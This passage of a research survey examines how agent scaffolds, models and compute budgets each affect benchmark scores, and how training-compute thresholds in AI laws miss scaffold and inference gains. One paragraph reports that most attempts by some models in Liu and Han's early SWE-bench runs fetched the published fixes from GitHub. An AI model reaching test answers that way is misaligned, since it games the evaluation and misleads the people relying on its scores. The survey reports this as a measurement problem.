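The typical model's score changed by about ten points between scaffolds, but the gains and losses nearly cancelled out, so the four differences average −0.1. Reporting only that average would suggest that the choice of scaffold hardly matters. Under the two-way decomposition, the scaffold explains almost none of the variation in this table, the model 47% and the interaction between them 53%. The interaction share includes luck, since the agents made few repeated attempts. Luck is unlikely to explain Gemini's result, because it scored 15 to 18 points lower in Claude Code in each of biology, chemistry and materials science, and physics. Seed2.1 Pro did better in Codex in the first two fields and in Claude Code in physics.

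In *Harness-Bench*, Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) found a similar dependence in a larger grid of ten models and seven scaffolds, tested on 274 tasks such as updating records and writing reports. No scaffold was best for every model. For nine of the models, the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 5.0 to 9.5 points. The tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 65.1 in OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose.

OpenCode was the best of the seven scaffolds for Qwen3.8-27B on this benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, Liu and Han found it the worst of three for the same model, 8 to 9 points behind the other two. One likely cause is that OpenCode does not ask the model to continue when a response reaches the output limit. This ended 34 attempts, and 33 of them failed. With a larger output limit, 99 of 146 attempts on the affected tasks succeeded, up from 86, though this gain could be due to chance. So a scaffold's effect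 can also depend on the tasks and on a single setting.

Wang and colleagues ran the most carefully repeated comparison, testing five open-weight models in five scaffolds, three times each, on 107 medical tasks. The model accounted for 58% of the variation, the scaffold for 12%, the interaction between them for 12% and reruns for 18%. On two kinds of task, finding facts in patient records and computing clinical scores, the scaffolds differed mainly in how often the agent delivered an answer at all. For one model, the share of attempts that ended with an answer varied by up to 54 percentage points between scaffolds. On questions that agents answered in every scaffold, scores usually differed by only 2 to 6 points.

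### Why the studies disagree

The table shows the gap between the lowest and highest scores when researchers changed only the model or only the scaffold. The Harness-Bench row includes only the eight strongest models because the other two scored well below them.

| Study and tasks | Models and scaffolds | Points moved by changing the model | Points moved by changing the scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
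| Zhang and colleagues, SWE-bench Verified | 3 and 3 | 2.5 to 5.0 | 8.5 to 13.0 |
| Vats and Golev, Terminal-Bench Pro | 2 and 3 | 4 to 10 | 2 to 8 |
| Yao and colleagues, Harness-Bench | 8 and 7 | 4.8 to 11.6 | 5.0 to 9.5 |
| Zhang and colleagues, SciWorkBench | 4 and 2 | 8.0 to 25.3 | 5.6 to 15.5 |
| Agents' Last Exam, as Liu and Han report it | 12 and 5 | 16.8 | 4.9 |

The scaffold's share of the variation in scores depends on which models a study includes. Suppose we add a much weaker model C to the invented table, and it scores 5 with the plain scaffold and 15 with the full one. The full scaffold's average gain drops only from 15 points to 13, but its share of the variation falls from 64% to 9%, and the model's share rises to 90%.

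The choice of models also changed the result in the medical study. On the tasks about long patient records, the variance between scaffolds was 0.64 times the variance between models when Wang and colleagues included all five models, and 1.45 times when they included only three. Zhang and colleagues chose three models because they were close together on a coding leaderboard, and they limit their claim to such cases. They say it would be refuted by a grid of comparable models on long tasks in which the models varied more than the scaffolds. The medical study does not refute the claim, because its models were not closely matched. The claim is useful for choosing between current leading models, but not for comparing models several years apart.

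A scaffold looks better when it is compared with a weak one. In the SWE-bench grid, the full scaffold beat the minimal one by 10 points on average but the improved one by only about 5. On a small version of SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 scored 46% in SWE-agent and 12% in HAL's general scaffold. That 34-point gap may be due more to how badly the general scaffold suited the task than to how good SWE-agent is. Gundlach and colleagues warn that their results depend on their choice of baseline, and that a baseline without tools would have made the other scaffolds look far better.

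The adapter, the code that connects a scaffold to a benchmark, can also affect scores. *Doc2Harness* (2026) cites a coding study, Claw-SWE-Bench, in which the choice of scaffold moved scores by 27.4 points and the choice of model by 29.4. Liu and Han point out that one scaffold in that study scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one.

**Scaffolds tuned to a benchmark.** Developers can build knowledge of a test into the scaffold. *SpatialBench* (2025) tested Claude Opus 4.5 on biological data that record where in a tissue each gene is active. The model scored 38.4% in a basic scaffold, 48.1% in Claude Code and 61.7% in a scaffold made for this kind of analysis. Replacing Opus with the smaller Claude Sonnet in Claude Code lowered the score by only 3 points. The specialist scaffold helps biologists who do this work, but its higher score is weak evidence of how it would perform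 on other tasks.

Benchmark tuning can also be automated. *Meta-Harness* (2026) describes a program that searches for better scaffolds. With the scaffold it found, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 37.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, compared with 29.8% in mini-SWE-agent. Several teams optimise for this benchmark, and *Meta-Harness* reports that the top score for Claude Opus 4.6 could not be reproduced from the public code of the team that achieved it. Leaderboard scores therefore reflect how much each team tuned for these 89 tasks as well as how good its scaffold is.

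Internet access can also distort a comparison between scaffolds. In Liu and Han's early runs, 71% of the attempts with DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix from GitHub. Liu and Han discarded those runs and blocked internet access. In a study without such a block, a scaffold with better web search could score higher by finding more of the published fixes.

Some scaffolds make a model work longer and use more tokens. *Autolab* (Xu, Huang et al., 2026) tested four models in three scaffolds on tasks such as making a program run faster. Kimi K2.6 scored 0.21 in a light scaffold and 0.64 in a version of mini-SWE-agent that instructed the model to keep optimising and not to submit early. The cost of an attempt rose from $0.40 to $2.05. Much of the gain may come from inference scaling, which the scaffold triggered with a few sentences of instructions.

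Scaffolds can also include repeated attempts, as in *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026). Claude Opus 4.6 solved 74.7% of Terminal-Bench 2 with one attempt per task. With five attempts per task in the same scaffold, and a second model choosing among them, the system reached 79.4%. If a leaderboard listed this system as a new scaffold, the gain would appear to come from scaffold design, though it took more than five times the computing. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified in a simple scaffold and 62.2% in the best public one. The best scaffolds of that period usually gave the model more tools or more computing, and often had prompts written for the benchmark's own steps.

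A study can separate the effect of extra computing from that of the scaffold's design by letting the plain scaffold use as many tokens as the full one. Suppose the full scaffold in the invented table uses five times as many tokens as the plain one, and model A reaches 52 in the plain scaffold with that larger budget. Then 12 points of its 20-point gain come from extra computing and 8 from the scaffold's design. Few published comparisons match token budgets this way.

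Extra spending does not always help. In Harness-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol cost about three times as much to run in the Nanobot scaffold as in OpenClaw, but fully completed fewer tasks.

### Compute-equivalent gain

A scaffold gain of ten points on one benchmark can't be compared directly with ten points on another. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed converting such gains into training compute. The calculation has four steps:

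1. Measure the score p of a model trained with compute C, without the added technique.
2. Measure the score p* of the same model with the technique.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the technique would need to score p*.
4. Divide C′ by C. The result is the compute-equivalent gain.

A gain of 5 means the technique helped as much as five times the training compute would have. Davidson and colleagues searched published results for cases in which a small model with a technique beat a larger model without it, and ran no experiments of their own. Each case gives a lower bound on the gain. For example, a 6-billion-parameter model with a trained verifier to select its answers did better on mathematics word problems than a 175-billion-parameter model without a verifier. The larger model had taken about 26 times the compute to train, so the gain was more than 26.

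| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost of each use, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| Toolformer, a model trained to use a calculator, search and other tools | more than 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | about the same |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | more than 9 on many benchmarks | about 10 times |
| Choosing the best of 100 answers with a verifier | more than 26 on mathematics | about 200 times |
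| LATS, a scaffold that searches through possible actions | more than 10 on short programming problems | about 80 times |

Most of the surveyed techniques had gains above 5, and some had gains above 20. Some techniques need extra training, called fine-tuning, which usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

The evidence for scaffolds was thin, and two of the scaffolds they examined had too little data for any estimate. The figure for LATS comes from one comparison, in which GPT-3.5 with LATS beat GPT-4 with ordinary prompting, and from outside estimates that GPT-4 took ten times as much compute to train as GPT-3.5. On another benchmark, they assumed that each tenfold increase in training compute adds 15 points, the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. LATS scored 39 points more than an earlier agent, which is equivalent to multiplying training compute by 10^(39/15), or about 400.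 If each tenfold increase added 20 points instead, the multiplier would be about 90. They describe the estimate as very uncertain.

The cost column also matters, because a technique can have a large compute-equivalent gain simply by running the model more. By the estimates Ord used, increasing training compute tenfold is worth about as much as increasing inference compute 30-fold. LATS used about 80 times the inference compute for a compute-equivalent gain of at least 10 times. The extra inference compute could therefore explain most or all of the known gain, although both figures are rough.

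Nobody appears to have published a compute-equivalent gain for scaffolds newer than the 2023 estimates. In *Forecasting future gains due to post training enhancements*, done for SaferAI, an organisation that assesses AI risks, Eli and Joel tried to derive a trend from the 2023 figures. They concluded that the data were insufficient and that new experiments were needed, especially on how well several techniques combine. Gundlach and colleagues cite the 2023 estimate for LATS and note that scaffolds have become much more complex since then, but they measure accuracy and cost rather than compute-equivalent gain.

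An update would be difficult. Companies rarely publish training compute, and newer models also differ in how much RL they received, so a larger model is no longer just the same model with more compute. On agent tasks, a model needs some scaffold even to begin, so step 1 often has no meaningful score. Researchers could start from a plain scaffold and use open-weight models with known training compute, but the result would depend on the plain scaffold they chose.

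### Reporting the scaffold with every score

If a score is reported with only the model's name, readers can't tell whether a better model, a better scaffold or a bigger budget produced it. Zhang and colleagues therefore propose publishing a "harness card" with every agent result. The card would describe where the agent runs and within what limits, its tools, how it manages context, when it retries or stops, what it logs, how it checks its work and which actions need permission.

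The right test depends on the question. To compare models, evaluators can run them all in one published scaffold, although the ranking then holds only for that scaffold. To predict performance in a product, they should use the product's own scaffold. Gundlach and colleagues suggest measuring a model's maximum ability by running it in several scaffolds and taking the best result. To tell whether a gain came from the model or the scaffold, evaluators need to test at least two of each on the same tasks, as in the invented table.

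Each comparison also needs reruns and a record of token use. Liu and Han recommend publishing the result of rerunning an unchanged agent next to every difference between scaffolds. Vats and Golev ask for tokens per solved task and a count of failures by type. In their tests, Goose mostly stopped when it got stuck, OpenHands more often handed in wrong solutions, and OpenCode more often ran out of time. Agents with similar pass rates can therefore need very different amounts of checking by their users.

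*Detecting Scaling Factors Beyond the Model* applies the same reasoning to claims that AI has solved open problems in mathematics. It adds a third category, the "world", to the model and the scaffold, because accessible knowledge and tools such as Lean can also contribute to a proof. It audited public reports and found that they left out information needed to separate the model's contribution from the support around it.

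## Do scaffold gains fade as models improve?

A company that builds a scaffold around today's model will probably run a better model in it within a year. Many developers expect the new model to need the scaffold less, because it will have learned in training to do what the scaffold did. Others expect the new model to gain more from a scaffold than the old one did.

### Two opposite expectations

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Rich Sutton (2019) concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that use ever more computing beat methods that build in human knowledge. In 1997, a program that relied on massive search beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. Most computer-chess researchers had been trying to encode how people understand the game. Search and self-play succeeded at Go about 20 years later, and speech recognition and computer vision followed a similar pattern. Sutton writes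 that built-in knowledge always helps at first, but progress then levels off, and the breakthrough comes from scaling up search and learning.

Many parts of a scaffold encode human knowledge of this kind, such as a developer's rule that the agent must plan first or a fixed division of labour between subagents. By Sutton's argument, a model trained with enough compute should learn to do the work better without them. Guo and colleagues report that developers increasingly train planning, tool use, checking and error recovery into the weights by having models practise in interactive environments.

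Sutton wrote before scaffolds for language models existed, and his essay gives no reason to expect every part of a scaffold to disappear. He names search as one of the two methods that keep improving with more computing, and a loop that generates many bug fixes and keeps one that passes the tests is a form of search.

Anthropic, which has rebuilt the same kind of scaffold for several generations of Claude, argues instead that useful scaffolds change as models improve but do not become fewer, because better models can attempt harder jobs on which new scaffolds help. A better model can also use a complicated scaffold more competently. For example, GPT-5 gained a great deal as a Recursive Language Model, while the much smaller Qwen3-8B performed poorly as one.

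Both claims can be true at once. Suppose a scaffold runs the tests and gives the model a second attempt if the first one fails, and each attempt succeeds independently with probability p. The success rate rises from p to 1 − (1 − p)², so

gain from the scaffold = p(1 − p)

The scaffold adds about 5 percentage points for a model that succeeds 5% of the time, 25 points at 50%, and 5 points again at 95%. On a fixed set of tasks, the gain grows as models improve until they succeed half the time, and then shrinks. On harder tasks, the same models may still be below 50%, where the gain is growing. A study can therefore find growing or shrinking gains, depending on how hard its tasks are for the models it tests.

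### Where gains have shrunk

With different scaffolds, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) scored between 33.6% and 53.6% on SWE-bench, while Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 (2025) scored between 73.2% and 77.6%. The spread fell from 20 points to 4.4, even though the second range covers two models.

Part of that fall is a ceiling effect, because a model that solves 73% of the tasks has only 27 points left to gain. Comparing odds, the ratio of solved to unsolved tasks, adjusts for this. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's odds were 2.28 times as high with the best scaffold as with the worst. The same factor would take a model from 73.2% to 86.2%, a gain of 13 points. The ceiling therefore explains about 7 of the 15.6 points by which the spread shrank. Some of the remaining 8.6 or so may reflect better scaffolds, since developers had probably stopped using the weakest 2024 designs by 2025. All three models are several generations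 old.

Ramp, a financial software company, more recently compared coding agents in their makers' own scaffolds and in a generic scaffold whose only tool is a shell. The blog post *Smart models probably don't need their own harness* (micjm, 2026) picks out the three models that lost the least performance in the generic scaffold and the three that lost the most. The index in the table is Artificial Analysis' overall measure of model ability.

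| Model | Index | Solved in own scaffold | Solved in generic scaffold | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52 | 67.8% | 71.2% | +3.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 62 | 73.4% | 73.0% | −0.4 |
| Muse Wonder | 41 | 58.6% | 57.8% | −0.8 |
| Grok 4.7 | 35 | 64.4% | 55.4% | −9.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 42 | 70.4% | 60.6% | −9.8 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 | 52.4% | 42.6% | −9.8 |

A ceiling effect can't explain this pattern, because Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 still failed more than a quarter of the tasks. Across the 13 models that micjm plotted, the stronger ones tended to lose less, but the index explained only 30% of the variation, and the trend just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051). Muse Wonder and GPT-6.1 Terra are only one point apart on the index, but their losses differ by nine points. The two strongest models in the table are both from Anthropic, so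 their results could reflect how Anthropic trains its models rather than how strong they are.

*Are Harnesses Worth the Cost?* (Jain, 2026) gives the clearest case of a scaffold that a strong model doesn't need. Naresh Jain, a software entrepreneur, asked agents to build a small web service that finds products for a shopping site. The service had to check incoming requests, call an ordering system and publish the first result of each successful search to a message queue. Every agent got the same written brief, and half also got interface specifications, examples, and tools that tested the code while they wrote it. Jain then used 178 acceptance tests that the agents had never seen to decide whether each finished service was acceptable.

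GPT-6 Sol passed all 178 tests in all ten runs, with or without the extra help. With it, the model used 10.5 times as many tokens, took nearly three times as long and cost $2.68 a run instead of $0.41. GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model, succeeded in 3 of 10 runs without the help and in all 10 with it. If the help had made no difference, a split that uneven would occur by chance about three times in a thousand.

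Sol had no room to improve on this one task, but it might have gained from the scaffold on a harder service. Ten successes in ten runs also don't prove perfect reliability, since a model that succeeds 80% of the time would get ten out of ten about one time in nine. For a buyer, the more useful result is that Luna with the scaffold was just as reliable in the test and cost $0.27 a run, a third less than Sol without it. So a scaffold can still make a cheaper model good enough after it stops helping the best one.

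For very small models, a scaffold can determine whether the model does any work at all. *Mingbird* (Wang and Huang, 2026) presents a scaffold for models small enough to run on a laptop. On tasks that require producing files, a model with about 2 billion parameters scored 0.821 out of 1 in this scaffold and 0.271 in the best of three others. In the other three scaffolds, the model mostly gave up early. Of its 54 runs there, 53 stopped within two minutes, although they were allowed at least ninety, and 31 scored zero.

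Mingbird inspects the working folder and rejects the model's claim to be finished if the files fail its checks. In a separate test on 18 new tasks, switching off five of the six finishing checks lowered the score by 0.152. Putting the same instruction in the task text did not close the gap, so enforcing the rule with ordinary code mattered. The comparison with the other scaffolds somewhat favors Mingbird, because developers designed those scaffolds for large models. Still, Wang and Huang think larger models supply the missing skills (noticing that a file is absent, or that an action keeps failing) themselves.

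A larger context window can also make part of a scaffold less useful. Fan and colleagues ran their coding scaffold with windows of 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. Shortening the history raised accuracy most with the smallest window, chiefly by preventing runs from failing when the window overflowed, and the gain shrank as the window grew. The most elaborate version let the model recall results that the scaffold had removed, but models rarely used this, and it didn't raise accuracy.

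### Where the strongest model gained most

The best evidence on the other side comes from *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026). Starace preregistered the study's predictions, publishing them before collecting the data. One was that the most capable models would depend least on the scaffold.

Starace tested five models on GAIA, the set of questions for general assistants, using 53 questions from Level 1 and 86 harder ones from Level 2, with three attempts at each. The models ran in three scaffolds:

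- The baseline is an ordinary agent loop.
- The planner-actor-rater scaffold gives the model three roles: one breaks the task into parts, one carries them out, and one reviews progress and can ask for revisions.
- The planner-then-executor scaffold has the model write a complete plan without tools and then start afresh with that plan and the tools.

When Claude models fetched web pages, Anthropic's interface sometimes returned an error code that the client software could not read, and the run failed. This mostly affected the two planning scaffolds. Starace therefore reported the results both with these failed runs counted as wrong and with them excluded. The table shows the gap between each model's best and worst scaffold, in percentage points.

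| Model | Level 1, faulty runs excluded | Level 2, faulty runs excluded | Level 2, faulty runs counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

On the easier Level 1 questions, the gap between the baseline and the scaffolded agent shrinks from the weakest Claude model to the strongest, as Starace predicted, but this doesn't happen on the harder Level 2 questions. With the faulty runs excluded, Opus has the largest gap at Level 2, where its accuracy rises from 56% in the baseline to 84% with planner, actor and rater. The formula for a second attempt gives a similar pattern, because Opus already answered 83% of Level 1 questions correctly in the baseline, which left little to gain, while its Level 2 baseline was near the middle of the range.

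The figure of 28 points is probably too high. It excludes the faulty runs, which were not a random sample because they were runs in which the model fetched web pages. Those runs may have been unusually hard or easy. A third analysis, limited to questions that every pairing of model and scaffold completed at least once, gave results close to those from counting the faulty runs as wrong. The true gap for Opus is probably between 14 and 28 points.

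Some of the gap may come from better tools rather than planning, because the baseline had no text editor and had a web browser in place of the search tool that the two planning scaffolds shared. Starace also ran every model with its reasoning mode off to control costs. Users of leading models usually leave reasoning on, and a scaffold that forces a model to plan may add less when the model already thinks at length before it acts.

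The planning scaffolds did change how the agents worked. At Level 2, baseline agents averaged 22 tool calls per attempt, compared with 8.8 for agents with a planner, actor and rater and 6.4 for agents with a planner and executor. After a failed tool call, the baseline reached the right answer 38% of the time, compared with 57% for planner, actor and rater and 51% for planner and executor.

Among the leading models from different companies, scaffold gains didn't follow capability. The planner-actor-rater scaffold clearly beat the baseline at Level 2 for the Claude models, but its small leads with Gemini and GPT-5.5 could be due to chance. Gemini did best with a plan followed by execution, which gave it the highest Level 2 score of any pairing (86%) at the lowest cost per right answer ($0.23). The study shows that scaffold gains don't have to shrink as models get stronger, but it is weak evidence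 that they generally grow.

### Developers remove parts

When a model learns to do what part of a scaffold did for it, developers can remove that part. Anthropic says that every component of a scaffold encodes an assumption about what the model can't do by itself, and that these assumptions become outdated as models improve. Over three models, Anthropic removed parts of its scaffold for building complete applications, starting with the context resets that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had needed.

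The version for Claude Opus 4.5 had three agents. A planner turned a request of a few sentences into a full specification. A generator built one feature at a time, in stages called sprints. An evaluator then clicked through the running application as a user would, and failed the sprint if any grade fell below a threshold. Before each sprint, the generator and the evaluator agreed on the criteria for completing it, and one agreement contained 27.

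Anthropic used both this scaffold and a single agent to build a program for making retro video games. The scaffold cost more than 20 times as much. The single agent's program looked right at first, but the game characters didn't respond to the player's input. The scaffold produced a game that worked, with some minor flaws.

Opus 4.6 could plan more carefully and work for longer. Anthropic first cut the scaffold back radically but could not match the earlier results, so it then removed one component at a time. The sprints proved unnecessary, as the generator worked coherently for over two hours without them. Anthropic kept the planner because the generator built applications with fewer features without it. The evaluator checked the work only after the build.

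When Opus 4.6 replaced Opus 4.5, the evaluator was no longer worth its cost on every task. With Opus 4.5, the builds were at the edge of what the generator could do well alone, and the evaluator caught important problems throughout. With Opus 4.6, the generator could do many of the same tasks well alone, so checking them was wasted effort. On a more ambitious job, a music production program that took about four hours and $124, the evaluator still found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the recording button captured no sound.

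This is one engineer's judgement of a few builds, without repeated runs or scores, and the published examples changed the application along with the model and the scaffold. The account is still useful because it describes separately what the parts of one scaffold did. Dividing the work into stages made up for a weakness that training later removed, while checking remained useful, but for harder tasks.

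### Developers train the model in its scaffold

A developer can also move a gain from the scaffold into the weights by training the model on successful runs in one scaffold. Most public training data for open-weight coding agents comes from runs in a single scaffold, OpenHands. In *DCAS*, Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026) tested models before and after training on such data, using SWE-bench Verified in four scaffolds, to measure how well the results of training carry over to other scaffolds.

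| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-swe-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, before the extra training | 25.2% | 26.8% | 27.6% | 14.0% |
| Nebius-SWE-Rebench-30B, trained from it | 49.7% | 46.0% | 35.8% | 20.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, before the extra training | 29.0% | 23.2% | 18.4% | 8.0% |
| SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B, trained from it | 52.6% | 44.2% | 8.4% | 37.6% |

Training raised the first model's score by 24.5 points in OpenHands, 19.2 in Claude Code and only 6.4 in mini-swe-agent. About three quarters of the OpenHands gain carried over to Claude Code and about one quarter to mini-swe-agent. The second model's performance collapsed in OpenCode because the model wrote its tool calls in a format that OpenCode couldn't read.

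Thangarajah and colleagues attribute the losses to training because the original models varied less between scaffolds. But training explains only part of the losses, since the original Qwen3-32B already ranged from 29% to 8%. Most of the skill gained in training was not specific to OpenHands. They tested four trained models in the three other scaffolds, and the trained model beat the one it started from in 11 of the 12 pairings.

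Thangarajah and colleagues suspect that models mainly learn a scaffold's planning habits, such as when to stop exploring and start editing. Asking two of the trained models to write a plan before starting work raised their scores in Claude Code and OpenCode by about 2 points. The team then trained a model on 576 successful Claude Code runs that each included a plan, and it improved in scaffolds it had not been trained in.

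The leading companies also train models with their own scaffolds in mind, but outside tests have found little benefit on average. Arjmandi (2026), in *Harness or Model?*, ran 80 private programming tasks, which no model could have seen in training, in each company's own scaffold and in a neutral one. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 48.8% in Anthropic's scaffold and 50.0% in the neutral one. GPT-5.5 solved 55.6% in OpenAI's and 54.4% in the neutral one. With only 80 tasks, the test could have missed a true advantage of several points. Claude's results also differed by type of task. Anthropic's scaffold was 9 points worse on the 61 tasks from software projects and 24 points better on the 19 contest problems. Arjmandi chose that division after seeing the data, so the difference needs replication before anyone relies on it.

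In Arjmandi's comparison, GPT-5.5 lost almost nothing in a neutral scaffold, whereas in Ramp's, two newer OpenAI models lost nearly ten points. Ramp's generic scaffold offered only a shell, so those models may have lost points because they rely on tools it lacked. Neither comparison separates the effect of missing tools from that of habits learned in training, and either can cause a loss outside the maker's scaffold.

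Training of this kind makes it harder to separate the model from the scaffold. If a company teaches its model to plan, the finished product scores the same with or without a planning tool, so the scaffold seems to have stopped mattering. The gain is still there, but it now comes from training, which the company does once.

### Models write the scaffold

The third change concerns who designs the scaffold. Several systems now have a coding agent improve a scaffold automatically while the weights of the model inside it stay fixed. Meta-Harness, which raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score on Terminal-Bench 2, works roughly like this:

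1. The system runs a starting scaffold on a set of validation tasks and saves the scaffold's code, its scores and a full record of each run.
2. A coding agent reads these files to find out why runs failed, and writes a new version of the scaffold. It may change any part of the code, including the prompts, the tools and the rule for stopping.
3. The system runs the new version on the same tasks and adds the results to the files.
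4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the budget runs out.
5. The system keeps the version with the best validation score.

Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HARNESSFLOW*, changed how the search decides what to improve next. An agent that always builds on the current best version can get stuck with a design that has no further potential. HarnessFlow keeps every working version in a tree, in which each version branches off the one it came from. It then adapts Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from Go programs:

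1. It makes a shortlist of the five versions with the highest validation scores.
2. It picks one of them at random, with higher chances for versions that score well and for versions that it has seldom tried to improve.
3. A coding agent modifies the chosen version. The agent can read the code and results of all earlier versions, and can borrow from a library of ready-made parts, such as note-keeping and loop control.
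4. The system runs the new version five times on about 100 validation tasks and adds it to the tree.
5. After 15 attempts, the system takes the version with the best validation score and tests it on other tasks that the search never used.

The chance of picking version i in step 2 is

(1 − ε) · e^(qᵢ/τ) / Σ e^(qⱼ/τ) + ε · [1/(1 + dᵢ)] / Σ [1/(1 + dⱼ)]

where qᵢ is the version's validation score, dᵢ is the number of times the search has already built on it, and both sums run over the shortlist. τ depends on how noisy the scores are, so a tiny lead in score counts for little. ε, set to 0.35, is the weight on neglected versions. Suppose the shortlist has only two versions, with τ = 0.02. Version A scores 0.74 and has three descendants, while version B scores 0.72 and has none. By score alone, B would have a 27% chance. The second term raises it to about 45%.

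Hong and colleagues tested both methods with GPT-5.4-mini on six benchmarks covering customer service, simulated apps, shopping, web research and programming. They repeated the test on three of these benchmarks with the larger GPT-5.4, rerunning the search for that model. The table shows average scores.

| Scaffold | Six benchmarks, GPT-5.4-mini | Three benchmarks, GPT-5.4-mini | Same three, GPT-5.4 |
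|---|---|---|---|
| Starting scaffold | 58.6 | 61.3 | 74.2 |
| Claude Code | 61.7 | 67.0 | 80.9 |
| Codex | 64.8 | 71.8 | 78.3 |
| Meta-Harness | 65.5 | 72.6 | 81.7 |
| HarnessFlow | 69.5 | 77.4 | 83.6 |

The last two columns are a direct test of fading, since only the model changes. HarnessFlow's gain over the starting scaffold falls from 16.1 points with GPT-5.4-mini to 9.4 with the larger GPT-5.4. But the larger model starts with fewer failures. HarnessFlow eliminates 42% of the failures with GPT-5.4-mini and 36% with GPT-5.4, and Meta-Harness eliminates 29% with both. So most of the apparent fading is a ceiling effect. On AppWorld, the benchmark of simulated apps, HarnessFlow's gain barely changes, from 8.8 points to 8.5.

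With the model fixed, the search had diminishing returns. The best validation score averaged 71.5% after three attempts, and twelve more attempts added only 2.7 points. Validation scores also overstate the result, because the search keeps the version that scored best, partly by luck. On SWE-bench Verified, four successive changes, including a way to look through a project's history, raised the validation score from 67.6% to 79.2%. On the unseen tasks, the final version scored 75.4%, against 67.1% for the starting scaffold.

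The way the search picks versions seems to matter. Choosing by score alone or by neglect alone lowered the average on three benchmarks from 79.3 to about 74, roughly Meta-Harness's level on those benchmarks. However, the error margins come from rerunning the finished scaffolds, so they don't show how much the result would vary if the whole search were repeated.

The search is a one-time cost of about $800 per benchmark, before the coding agent's own costs. That covers 8,000 runs (16 rounds of five runs on each of 100 tasks) at the finished scaffold's ten cents a task. The finished scaffold cost about 41% as much to run as Codex, so a company that would otherwise have used Codex would recover the $800 after roughly 6,000 tasks. But the method needs an automatic grader, and many kinds of work have none.

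Other groups report similar gains. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin and colleagues, 2026) raised a coding agent's score on Terminal-Bench 2 from 69.7 to 77.0 without changing the model, and reports that the improved scaffold also helped on other tasks and with other models. But a stronger model is not automatically better at improving scaffolds. *Harness Self-Evolution*, a summary of a 2026 study, reports that writing good scaffold updates and benefiting from them are separate abilities, and that neither reliably goes with the other or with how well the model does tasks to begin with.

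Sutton's argument has different implications for scaffolds that are designed automatically. Sutton warned against building researchers' own discoveries into systems and recommended general methods that make such discoveries through search. HarnessFlow is such a search, apart from its library of human-made parts, and removing the library lowered its average across the three benchmarks by only 1.6 points. Developers can also rerun the search when a new model arrives, so replacing an outdated scaffold takes some computing rather than months of engineering.

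*Harness Engineering for Self-Improvement* (Weng, 2026) connects this work to recursive self-improvement, the old idea of an AI system that improves itself and then uses the improvement to make more. It describes common patterns in scaffolds, such as using files as lasting memory and handing work to subagents, and then methods for optimising scaffolds automatically. According to NeuronFeed, Weng surveyed 35 papers and places self-improvement in the software around the model, whereas earlier accounts had the system rewriting its own weights.

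Weng expects models to absorb many scaffold improvements eventually, but writes that "the need to specify goals and context will not disappear". However capable the model is, someone still has to tell it which discount the shop intended to offer. In a post announcing the essay, Weng says it is hard to forecast how far self-improvement will depend on scaffolds, and that work on them will probably turn towards systems that improve themselves and carry out research automatically. If that research produces better models, a scaffold gain could help train the next model and end up in its weights.

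## What happens to rules and limits based on training?

Several AI safety laws apply only to models whose training used more than a certain amount of computing. Longer thinking and better scaffolds can make a model more capable without adding to that amount, so these laws may not cover some of the models that lawmakers meant to regulate.

### Why laws count training operations

Lawmakers need a way to identify powerful models before anyone releases them. Training compute is useful for this because developers choose it in advance, and under the scaling laws more of it usually produces a more capable model. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that regulators can detect and count computing power, that suppliers can withhold it, and that only a few companies make the necessary chips. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful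 operations a second, a training run of 10^26 operations keeps 30,000 chips busy for about three months, so a threshold that high spares universities and small companies.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The provider must then test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk.

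California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10^26. New York's RAISE Act uses the same figure and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has passed a similar law, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as rules on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

Besides pretraining, California counts the computing a developer uses for any later fine-tuning, RL or other material changes, and the EU counts the computing used to generate synthetic training data. Neither counts the computing a model uses when it answers customers.

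### What the count leaves out

Suppose a developer trains a model with 5 × 10^25 operations, half of California's threshold, and a customer then runs it in a scaffold with a compute-equivalent gain of 5. On tasks that suit the scaffold, the system performs like a model trained with 2.5 × 10^26 operations, but its official count is still 5 × 10^25. Gradient Flow's *AI Governance at the Crossroads* calls inference scaling a blind spot for this reason.

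RL counts toward training compute, but it can add a lot of ability for few operations. In Ord's illustration, the tenfold increase in RL between o1 and o3 raised total training compute by only 9%. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, had already warned that frontier AI laws largely assume that more advanced models will come from bigger pretraining runs.

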